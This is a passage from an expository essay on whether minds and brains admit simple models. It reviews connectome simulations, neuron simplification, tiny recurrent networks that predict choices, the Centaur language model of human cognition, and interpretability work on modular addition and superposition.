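The tests on feeding and grooming covered only a small part of what a fly does. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the same neuron model, with the same parameter values, on a connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Their network has 172,433 units. They chose 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success before running the tests. They also ran each test on a rewired network, in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners.

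Seven pathways passed. In general, a pathway passed if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input synapses and failed if it supplied 0.03 per cent or less. One failure was in the escape response, where a large neuron called the giant fibre activates the motor neuron for jumping. The connectome shows only 13 synapses between them, 8 on one side of the body and 5 on the other. By the arithmetic above, a spike through 8 synapses raises the voltage by only a third of a millivolt. Gap junctions also join these cells in a real fly, but the connectome omits them. When Minnick and colleagues added the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side to stand in for the gap junctions, the motor neuron fired.

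Two of the seven successes are doubtful. Both involve neurons that steer a walking fly, and the model passed if driving them on one side increased leg activity on that side. But in a simulated body, this increase turns the fly away from the driven side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Real steering neurons seem to work partly by reducing leg activity, which is impossible in a network with no background activity. When the researchers gave every neuron a little background activity, one of the two steering types did reduce leg activity, though by slightly less than their criterion required. But adding a missing detail can break something that worked without it, and here the background activity weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed.

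Minnick and colleagues then let the network control a simulated body in arenas with 32 sources of odour. The fly reached 95 per cent of them with the measured wiring and 18 per cent with the rewired network. But the wiring contributed less than these figures suggest. The network supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was, and a hand-written rule set the direction of each turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. In a smaller arena with three sources, a fly without its mushroom body, a region involved in smell and learning, never reached any of them. When the researchers held the attractiveness value constant, the fly reached all three in every run, so a constant could replace 4,608 neurons for this task.

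The constant could not have replaced them in an experiment on learning. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells respond to any one odour, but in the model 68 per cent responded to either of two test odours, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. This was good enough for finding food, but it disrupted learning. When the researchers simulated punishment, the fly learned to avoid the odour even if the odour had been absent at the time. After they reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent, the fly learned only when odour and punishment came together.

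The hand-written rules were at least fixed. Minnick and colleagues mention another project that connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through a trained decoder, a program that learns to translate the network's activity into movements. The body walked like a fly. If the decoder is flexible enough, good behaviour is only weak evidence about the wiring behind it.

### Replacing detailed cells with points

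Researchers can measure the loss from simplification more directly by starting with a detailed model and removing the detail. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built a model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons, each with its branches and ion channels. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues, 2016), members of the project turned each of these cells into a point neuron.

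For the conversion, the researchers first moved all the synapses from the branches to the cell body. A signal from a distant branch reaches the cell body late and much weakened, so they added a filter to each synapse to reproduce these effects. For the farthest branches, the filter had a time constant of up to 35 milliseconds and removed more than 90 per cent of the signal. They then fitted each cell with an extended integrate-and-fire model that had 14 adjustable numbers. About a fifth of the fits failed, and for those cells they used a model fitted successfully to another cell of the same type.

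The simplified network kept much of the detailed model's behaviour. In the detailed model, raising the calcium level around the cells switches the network from irregular activity to synchronised bursts. Without the filters, the simplified network began bursting at a higher calcium level and showed fast rhythms that the original lacked. Adding the filters restored the original behaviour, and most of it remained after the cells were reduced to points. When the researchers simulated the flick of a whisker, individual cells also responded much as their detailed counterparts had.

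However, the responses at the centre of the network were about 25 per cent weaker and spread much less to its edges. The activity of separate groups of cells also became less similar, and the similarity fell off over a shorter distance, 176 micrometres instead of 284. Raising the calcium level removed some of the differences, but this one mostly remained. The simplified cells were also too active when the network should have been quiet. The researchers had fitted them to conditions like those in a living brain, and the fit was worse under other conditions.

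Rössert and colleagues call a request for a minimal version of a brain model incomplete and ask, "Minimal for what purpose?" A researcher could use the point neurons to find out when the network starts to burst, but should be wary of using them to study how a touch signal spreads across the cortex. The comparison is only between two models, and the detailed one had no gap junctions or long-term learning, so the experiment can't show whether leaving those out matters.

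### How complicated one neuron is

The filters in that study can imitate delay and weakening, but not computation inside the branches. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much computation the branches do. They took a detailed model of one large neuron from rat cortex, fed it random input through thousands of synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond.

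A network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. In the preprint, imitating the detailed cell well took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. A channel is roughly a unit applied at every moment in time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC, the Hebrew University institute where the three work, estimates in its *In the Spotlight* that imitating one cortical neuron takes about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

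Nearly all of this depth came from the NMDA receptors at the cell's synapses. These receptors respond much more strongly when the surrounding piece of branch is already active, so neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units fitted it about as well. A modeller can therefore preserve most of what makes this cell complicated by including these receptors.

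The number of layers is easy to overinterpret. Beniaguev and colleagues call it an upper bound, since a smaller network might exist that their training did not find. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, their networks were already nearly as accurate with four layers. The networks were also trained to imitate a computer model of a cell, with random input that may not resemble what a cell receives in a working brain. The number of layers needed also depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that earlier studies predicted a cell's average firing rate instead of the timing of each spike, and a 2003 study by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that two layers were enough.

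A cell may have a short description even if the network that imitates it is large. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, but the model it imitates consists of a branching shape, a dozen kinds of ion channel and a few kinds of synapse, all following known equations. The network is a much longer description of the same behaviour, but it runs several orders of magnitude faster.

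Even if it takes hundreds of point neurons to match one cell, this work may be compatible with the Blue Brain result, where each cell was replaced with a single point. Most of the behaviour that survived the replacement, such as the onset of bursts, involves the combined activity of many cells, and errors in the timing of single spikes may matter little to it. Such errors would matter a great deal if the brain used the computations inside branches to recognise things or store memories. Whittington and Dorrell guessed that these branches have little influence on which algorithms a brain uses. Neither this work nor the Blue Brain study tests that guess, because neither model had a task to perform.

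### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that size is not the main obstacle to understanding a brain. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Yet no model reproduces everything the worm does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce nervous systems in computers, gives several reasons.

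The wiring diagram does not show what the parts do. Researchers think few of the worm's neurons fire spikes. Many send graded signals instead, so a modeller can't use one standard firing rule. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few cells. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to estimate many ion channels from those of other animals. Its simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet find food by smell or learn.

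Many signals also bypass the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 pairings between a peptide and a receptor it activates. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections may also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters.

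Recordings of the worm's neural activity could fill some of these gaps, but they are limited too. In one of the larger studies, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms, less than twice a second and for 16 minutes per worm. Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that if those predictions kept improving with more data at the same rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

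The most advanced model so far is BAAIWorm, from 2024, which steers a simulated body towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that it includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Its builders checked five of these against electrical recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Because the resemblance is partly a result of this fitting, it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new experiment would be.

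The fly model has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet it made many correct predictions with a single adjustable number. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fly model only had to trace signals from the senses to a few output neurons, while the worm models are meant to produce a whole animal's behaviour. It still suggests that neuron count is a poor guide to how hard a nervous system is to model. A standard spiking unit reasonably approximates many of the fly's neurons, but few of the worm's.

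This is a problem for the threshold argument if complexity means the number of parts. The worm has few enough neurons for a person to memorise all their names, yet its behaviour is still hard to explain. That difficulty doesn't show that no simple explanation exists, because researchers have lacked basic measurements that any explanation would have to fit.

### Two very large simulations

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012, has about 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons, far fewer than a mouse's brain. It takes images of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, such as copying a digit, recalling a list and completing a pattern, and switches between them without any change to the model. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list more accurately than the middle.

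Spaun's designers decided what each group of neurons should compute, then calculated connections that would make it do so. The model is a test of their theory of how the parts of a brain work together. It shows that such an arrangement can perform all eight tasks with simple neurons, and its human-like errors are some evidence that people's memory for lists works in a similar way. These results can't establish that a real brain has those connections. Rössert and colleagues, who mention Spaun among other point-neuron models, complain that most such models are based on ad hoc assumptions instead of biological data.

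In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions took nearly the opposite approach. They used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, including each neuron's branches and ion channels. The simulation wasn't designed to recognise digits or remember lists, and it doesn't do either.

So far, the simulation has mainly shown that one of this size is possible. In principle, a researcher could use it to ask questions that make no sense for Spaun, such as how activity across the cortex would change if a drug blocked one kind of ion channel. But the answer would be only as accurate as the simulation's billions of connections, and experimenters have measured only a small fraction of those in a real mouse. Simulations this detailed also run into Bonini's paradox. *Mechanistic bridges from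 receptors to whole-brain dynamics* argues that spiking models of a whole hemisphere do not replace coarse-grained ones, because they rest on many assumptions and take so much computing power to run that researchers can't easily explore them or work out why they behave as they do.

Spaun has about a quarter as many neurons as the mouse simulation, and its neurons are much cruder, but only Spaun does something a psychologist would recognise. Its abilities come from how its designers organised it. Adding neurons or biological detail to a model doesn't supply that organisation unless the data used to build the model already contain it.

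### Looking for a simple explanation that exists

After a century of research, neuroscientists have no simple account of how a brain works, and some people take this as a sign that there isn't one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of that research on a system that certainly has a simple account, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineering students learn how such a chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with circuits for operations such as addition, and stores the result.

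Other researchers had already photographed the chip and traced every connection. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring to run three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated the games as the chip's behaviours. They could record the activity of every transistor and damage any of them.

First they removed the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the other 385 affected some games but not others. Each of these is part of a basic circuit, such as one that adds numbers, that the affected games happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

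Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, as neurons in the visual system do, but none of them had a direct role in brightness. Averaged activity showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for finding which regions influence each other got some connections right but missed an obvious one. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

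Jonas and Kording's perfect wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip, because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, but it didn't help them explain the chip. Biologists don't know as exactly what each neuron in the worm's wiring diagram does.

The experiment shows that a failed search for a simple explanation can be weak evidence that none exists. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a simple explanation. If their methods would find an existing explanation nine times out of ten, a failure should lower that chance to 9 per cent. If the methods would find one only one time in ten, a failure should lower the chance only to 47 per cent. The methods Jonas and Kording tried seem closer to the second case.

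However, they recorded the chip only while the games were starting, and they think removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. More recent methods might also have done better. A small team of engineers also designed the chip in separate modules that people could follow, whereas brains evolved without any pressure to be easy to explain. The study therefore gives good reason to keep looking for a simple explanation of the brain, but no evidence that one exists.

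### What would settle the necessary level of detail

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also has to reproduce the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Nobody knows which level a faithful emulation needs. Some experts think neurons and their connections are enough, while others would include individual molecules. Gap junctions, neuropeptides, hormones and glia may all matter, or only some of them may.

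To find out whether a detail matters, researchers need to compare models with and without it against data from the same animal. They can rarely do this fairly at present, because connectomes and recordings of activity usually come from different individuals, and most connectomes contain little information about the molecules at each synapse. A modeller can often adjust the unmeasured values until a model fits, whether or not it includes the right details. Recordings of undisturbed activity don't solve this, because models with different internal causes can produce the same activity.

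The most useful data would therefore come from experiments that interfere with the nervous system. Researchers would activate or silence each neuron in an animal, record how all the others respond, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. They could fit rival models to part of the data and test them on the rest, including behaviour and interventions not used in the fitting. If a model without neuropeptides predicted the results as well as one with them, researchers could leave neuropeptides out of models of those behaviours.

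Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Philip Shiu of the fly study, recommend starting with the worm, the young zebrafish and the fruit fly. For the worm, they suggest mapping the connectomes of 100 individuals to see how much the wiring varies, and making one map sharp enough to show every gap junction reliably. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated 16,500 dollars per neuron for the first worm connectome to about 100 dollars in recent zebrafish projects. Recording neural activity is further behind, and no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. The best results are about 80 per cent in young zebrafish, and even these recordings are usually too slow to show individual spikes.

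The largest recordings of a mouse brain cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They hope that researchers can learn from small animals how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, and then use the same rules in mammals. That will work only if the rules hold in both. They are easiest to learn in the worm, but the worm's rules may also transfer least well, because it has so few spiking neurons and relies so heavily on neuropeptides.

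## How few variables are enough to predict choices

A psychologist can ignore the brain's parts and ask only what a person or animal will choose next. A model that predicts this needs a summary of what has happened so far and a rule for turning that summary into a choice. The summary may require many numbers, or only one or two.

### Networks with one to four units

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) counted the variables needed to predict choices in six tasks where animals or people learn from rewards. In the simplest, reversal learning, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, until these odds swap without warning. In the two-stage task, a rat makes one of two choices, each of which usually leads to a different place but sometimes leads to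 the other choice's usual place. One place gives rewards more often than the other. Mice did a harder version, in which the usual destinations of the two choices also swapped from time to time.

Most psychological models of such learning keep a running value for each option and adjust it after every outcome, while others calculate the probability that an option is currently the better one. Ji-An and colleagues compared more than 30 of these classical models with very small recurrent neural networks, each fitted to a single animal. Both kinds of model take in the last choice and its outcome, update a few internal variables, and give a probability for each possible next choice. Each unit in a network holds one of these variables.

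A model's variables change from trial to trial, while its parameters are the fixed numbers in its update rule. The classical models had 2 to 10 parameters, while networks with one or two units had 40 to 80. The extra parameters let the networks learn rules that no psychologist had thought of, but also made it easier for them to fit chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, the researchers divided each animal's choices into ten parts. They used nine to train a model and choose its settings, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

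The networks predicted the unseen choices better than the classical models in every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. Two units were enough for the monkeys and rats, and four for the mice in the harder task, and larger networks did no better. The threshold argument gives no reason to expect such a small model to match a monkey's choices, so if choosing between two options has a complexity threshold, it must be very low.

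Researchers define the dimensionality of behaviour as the smallest number of summaries of the past needed to predict future behaviour as well as possible. For most individual animals it was 1 or 2 in the two simpler tasks, and between 1 and 4 in the harder one. Even the best possible prediction can be poor, so low dimensionality doesn't mean that behaviour is predictable. An animal that chose by tossing a coin would have a dimensionality of zero, because no summary of the past would help to predict its choices.

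Dimensionality also doesn't measure how complicated a rule is. In principle, a single number can store an animal's whole history. For example, the number could start at 0 and be updated after each trial by adding 1 if there was a reward, then halving the result either way. The outcomes reward, no reward, reward would give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, and the digits after the point match the three outcomes. Ji-An and colleagues therefore treat the number of variables and the flexibility of the rule as separate kinds of complexity. Their two-unit networks are simple in their number of variables but less simple in their rules.

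### Reading a network as a moving point

A tiny network is useful because a person can see what it does. If it has one unit and the animal has two options, its whole state can be described by one number, L, the logarithm of the odds that the animal will choose option A over option B. The animal is indifferent when L = 0 and prefers A when L is positive. Ji-An and colleagues plotted how much each kind of outcome changed L from every starting value.

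In a simple classical model, a reward for choosing A might move L a quarter of the way towards 2, and no reward might move it a quarter of the way towards 0. At L = 1, the animal chooses A 73 per cent of the time. A reward raises L to 1.25 and the chance of choosing A to 78 per cent, while no reward lowers them to 0.75 and 68 per cent. Rewards have a larger effect when they are surprising. If the animal prefers B and L is −1, a reward for A moves L three times as far, to −0.25, and raises the chance of choosing A from 27 to 44 per cent.

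An ideal observer that knows how the task works would learn differently. If it thinks A has a 50 per cent chance of being the better option, one reward for A raises that to 70 per cent. If it starts at 5 per cent, the same reward raises it to only 11 per cent, because one surprising result is weak evidence against a firm belief. The observer also treats a failure of A exactly like a success of B.

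The one-unit network for one monkey looked more like the classical model. Surprising rewards had large effects, and failures pushed the monkey towards indifference. But the speed of learning also depended on how strong the monkey's preference already was, which none of the classical models allowed for.

The state of a two-unit network is a point on a plane. In one monkey's network, each unit held the value of one option. When a chosen option went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the other option's value rather than towards zero, as the researchers had expected. If the chosen option was worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, a drift of a quarter of the gap per failure would take the chosen option to 0.7 after one failure and 0.625 after two. After many failures, the monkey would be nearly indifferent between the two. Ji-An and colleagues took this one-line rule from the network and added it to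 a classical model, which then predicted almost as well as the network.

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) describes a more direct way to find such rules. A language model writes short programs that predict choices, and researchers can read the programs as hypotheses about how people and animals learn.

### People seem to need more variables

Ji-An and colleagues found that small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject to beat the classical models. Animal experiments often provide that many, but each person in the human experiments had completed only 150 to 200.

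To solve this, the researchers trained a larger "teacher" network, with 20 units, on everyone's choices, labelled by individual. They then trained a small "student" network for each individual to match the teacher's probabilities. A probability such as 73 per cent carries more information than the fact that someone chose A, and the teacher has also learned from other people who behave similarly. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

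| Task | Subjects | Units in the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning, two options | 2 monkeys | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 2 |
| Two-stage with changing destinations | 17 mice | 4 |
| Reversal learning, three options | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5 to 20 |
| Two-stage with a further choice at the second stage | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 |

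Even with two to four units, the networks predicting people's choices beat all the classical models with the same number of variables. But the best networks for people were larger than the best ones for animals. Ji-An and colleagues suggest this is because the human tasks offered more options or more varied rewards, and because human thinking is richer.

These sizes are only estimates. A network can miss a variable if it changes very slowly or there is too little data, and it may need extra units to represent a complicated rule for a few variables. The researchers checked the method on simulated learners whose number of variables they knew, and the best network for each had the right number of units.

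### A richer memory than the standard models allow

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, studied the four-option task more closely. They collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people. Each option gave between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drifted over time. Guessing would predict 25 per cent of choices correctly. The best classical model, which had six parameters, predicted 60.6 per cent of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, and a general recurrent network predicted 68.3 per cent.

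To find out what the classical model lacked, Eckstein and colleagues made it more flexible one step at a time. They first replaced its equations with small neural networks that could learn any update rule, but an option's new value still depended only on its old value and the latest reward. Accuracy barely changed, at 60.8 per cent, so the equations were not the problem. Letting the update also depend on the values of the other options raised accuracy to 65.4 per cent. Adding a separate memory of past rewards and choices raised it to 68.3 per cent, matching the general network.

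In the standard models, the values that guide the next choice are also the only record of the past. The improved model also has a memory that affects choices only indirectly, by changing how much a given reward is worth. Some parts of this memory follow the last few rewards, and others reflect the whole history.

People were more likely to stay with an option whose payments had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. A model that starts each option's value at 50 and moves it halfway towards each reward can predict the opposite. If one option has paid 40 points and then 60, and another has paid 80 and then 60, the model's values are 52.5 for the first and 62.5 for the second, so it predicts that people are more likely to stay with the second, whose payments fell.

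People also chose the same option many times in a row or tried all four in turn. A standard compression program could therefore shorten their choice sequences more than those of the model with flexible equations but no separate memory. In this case, the model was too simple, and its choices were less regular than those of the people it represented.

Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, so some of the improvement may come from differences between people rather than from how each person learns. Their further analyses suggest that this does not explain the main results. They also found that the general network's advantage grew with the amount of data, so researchers with less data could have concluded that the classical model was nearly good enough.

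### One very large model for 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the opposite extreme of size. The model, Centaur, is a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. It was trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. This training left the original parameters fixed and adjusted only an added set about 0.15 per cent as large.

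Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back for this purpose. It predicted these people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they compared the two. On average (geometric mean), Centaur gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models.

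Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. It predicted choices in a familiar task whose story now involved magic carpets instead of spaceships, and in a game with three options, although its training data included similar games only with two options or more than three. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than the original Llama did, though the researchers had deliberately left that subject out of Psych-101. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters did well on experiments similar to its training data but was less reliable on new ones.

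### Whether Centaur explains anything

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They point out that a theory of memory has to rule some things out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one. They also object that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because training on those choices adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, and Binz and colleagues tested the trained model on people who weren't in the training data.

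In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that in their tests it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that they could get it to give reaction times of one millisecond. These failures matter even if the goal is only prediction, because they show that Centaur can be badly wrong about experiments unlike those it learned from. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a later study that casts doubt on whether Centaur responds to the meaning of the questions at all.

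Centaur's accuracy is also less distinctive than it first seemed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* compared it with several other language models on a two-stage task. All of them predicted people's choices better than the psychological model, and the best of them was not significantly worse than Centaur. The paper concludes that accurate prediction shows a model is competent, not that it works like a person.

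One reply is that a simulated participant doesn't have to explain anything. Musslick (2025) compares it to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. But Musslick adds that a simulator must reproduce the patterns people show in experiments, including new ones. Bowers's tests suggest Centaur doesn't always do so.

Binz and colleagues make the better reply that a model nobody understands can help people find one they can understand. They looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

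The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which gave a short formula that fitted as well as Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, the first rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the final formula 71.7.

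The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recalls that Hodgkin and Huxley's four variables both predicted and explained a nerve cell's spike, and warns that AI is separating prediction from explanation. In the product experiment, Centaur helped reconnect prediction and explanation by showing which choices a better explanation should be able to predict. Centaur has 70 billion parameters but had no advantage over a one-line formula in that experiment. However, it can be used on many experiments, and nobody has shown that a short formula could do that.

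### Do simple tasks make minds look simple?

Ji-An and colleagues warn that we should expect low dimensionality when an animal has only two options and always chooses in the same situation. In reversal learning, an ideal observer needs to track only one number, the probability that A is currently the better option. An animal could remember much more, but this would not improve its choices.

Ji-An and colleagues found the same effect in an artificial network with 48 units, which they trained to earn as much reward as possible in a two-stage task. It learned to behave very much like an ideal observer with one variable. The task kept its behaviour simple, since a network of that size has room for far more complicated behaviour.

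Behaviour can be complex even in a simple task. A monkey could choose A only when its last seven outcomes formed some favourite pattern, and a model would then need a richer summary of past outcomes to predict its choices. Networks with one or two units predicted the monkeys' choices very well, which is some evidence that the monkeys behaved simply in this task, but little evidence about how they behave elsewhere.

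The best networks had two units for the simplest animal tasks and between 5 and 20 for the human ones. This fits the idea that the task determines how many variables are needed, but the species, the number of options and the training method also differed. A better experiment would give the same people versions of one game with 2, 4, 8 and 16 options, with each option's reward drifting independently. An ideal learner would need at least one variable per option. Researchers would collect thousands of choices from each person in each version and find the smallest network that predicted new choices as well as any larger one.

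Researchers would also have to run simulated learners with known numbers of variables through the same games, to check that the method could detect 16 variables from that much data. If the number of variables that best predicted people's choices kept rising with the number of options, the low figures from simpler games would mainly reflect the games. If that number levelled off at, say, six for people but kept rising for the simulated learners, the limit would lie in the people.

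A second version could keep the four options but replace the abstract symbols with familiar things, such as restaurants. People could then use what they know about food, prices and neighbourhoods, knowledge that Lillicrap and Kording consider incompressible. If the best network for this version were much larger, the game with symbols would have left part of what people can do untested.

Even if six variables were enough to predict a person's choices in every game, the person's mind would not necessarily be six-dimensional, because they might use a different six each time. Researchers could test this by fitting one network to the same person's choices across dozens of unrelated tasks. If the network's best size hardly grew as they added tasks, the person would be reusing a few variables. If it grew with nearly every new task, there could be a compact model for each task but none for the person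 as a whole. The weaker performance of Centaur's smaller version on new experiments is only faint evidence for the second outcome, since a smaller language model may just be worse at understanding an unfamiliar experiment from its written description.

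## Whether large trained networks can be explained by smaller ones

A network fitted to a person's choices may work quite differently from the person, and nobody can read the person's synapses to check. Researchers who study artificial networks, by contrast, can read every weight, switch off any part and rerun any experiment. If small models can explain large systems with mind-like abilities, that should be easiest to show in artificial networks. One approach is to train a tiny network on a simple task, work out how it does the task and look for the same mechanism in large networks. Another is to simplify a network after training and study the simplified version in its place.

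### A network that adds by turning

The best-known success of the first approach is a network that adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 0 follows 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Based on the dimensions they report, the transformer has roughly 227,000 weights.

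The network turned out to represent addition as rotation. Suppose each number is a turn around a circle, with 1 equal to 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. Then 100 is a turn of 318.6 degrees and 20 is a turn of 63.7, which add up to 382.3. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a turn of 370 degrees ends where a turn of 10 degrees does. In the same way, a turn of 382.3 degrees ends at 22.3, the position of 7.

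The network stores the sine and cosine of each turn and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the combined turn. The right answer, 7, scores 1, but on this circle its neighbour 8 would score 0.998, which is too close. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. On the first circle, 8 scores only 0.71, but 15 scores 0.998 because eight steps make almost one full turn. On the second, 15 lies nearly opposite 7 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4.

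Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made its performance much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its error by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas, which raised an already tiny error by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. A one-page description therefore accounts for the behaviour of a network with 227,000 weights.

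The explanation also accounted for a sudden jump in the network's accuracy on new sums. The network first memorised its training examples, and began to get new sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Because the researchers knew which frequencies to look for, they could see the rotation method developing from about pass 1,400. But they needed the explanation to find this early sign, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

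But modular addition has a one-line definition, so it isn't surprising that a network can do it in a simple way. The explanation also doesn't cover every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms, although it argues that they share a more abstract algorithm. If two networks of similar size can add in different ways, we can't assume that the details of one apply to a network a million times larger.

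Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also have a short explanation, but researchers missed it at first, as they did with the games chip. They looked for a few key frequencies and found that the networks seemed to use all of them, so the task appeared to have no neat solution. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were using the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When numbers are described by their exponents, only a few frequencies stand out.

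### Fitting five concepts into two neurons

Language models have to represent far more than remainders. Researchers found that many individual neurons in these networks responded to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concludes that individual neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand.

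In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied very small networks and proposed that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons may give each concept its own combination of neurons, so that the combinations overlap. They called this superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one of their networks, which had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

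The idea works even with five concepts and two neurons. The activity of two neurons is a point on a plane, so each concept can be an arrow in that plane, 72 degrees from the next. To check for a concept, the network measures how far the activity points along that concept's arrow. If only "dog" is present, "dog" scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81. The network can then subtract 0.31 from every score and set negative results to zero, which leaves only "dog".

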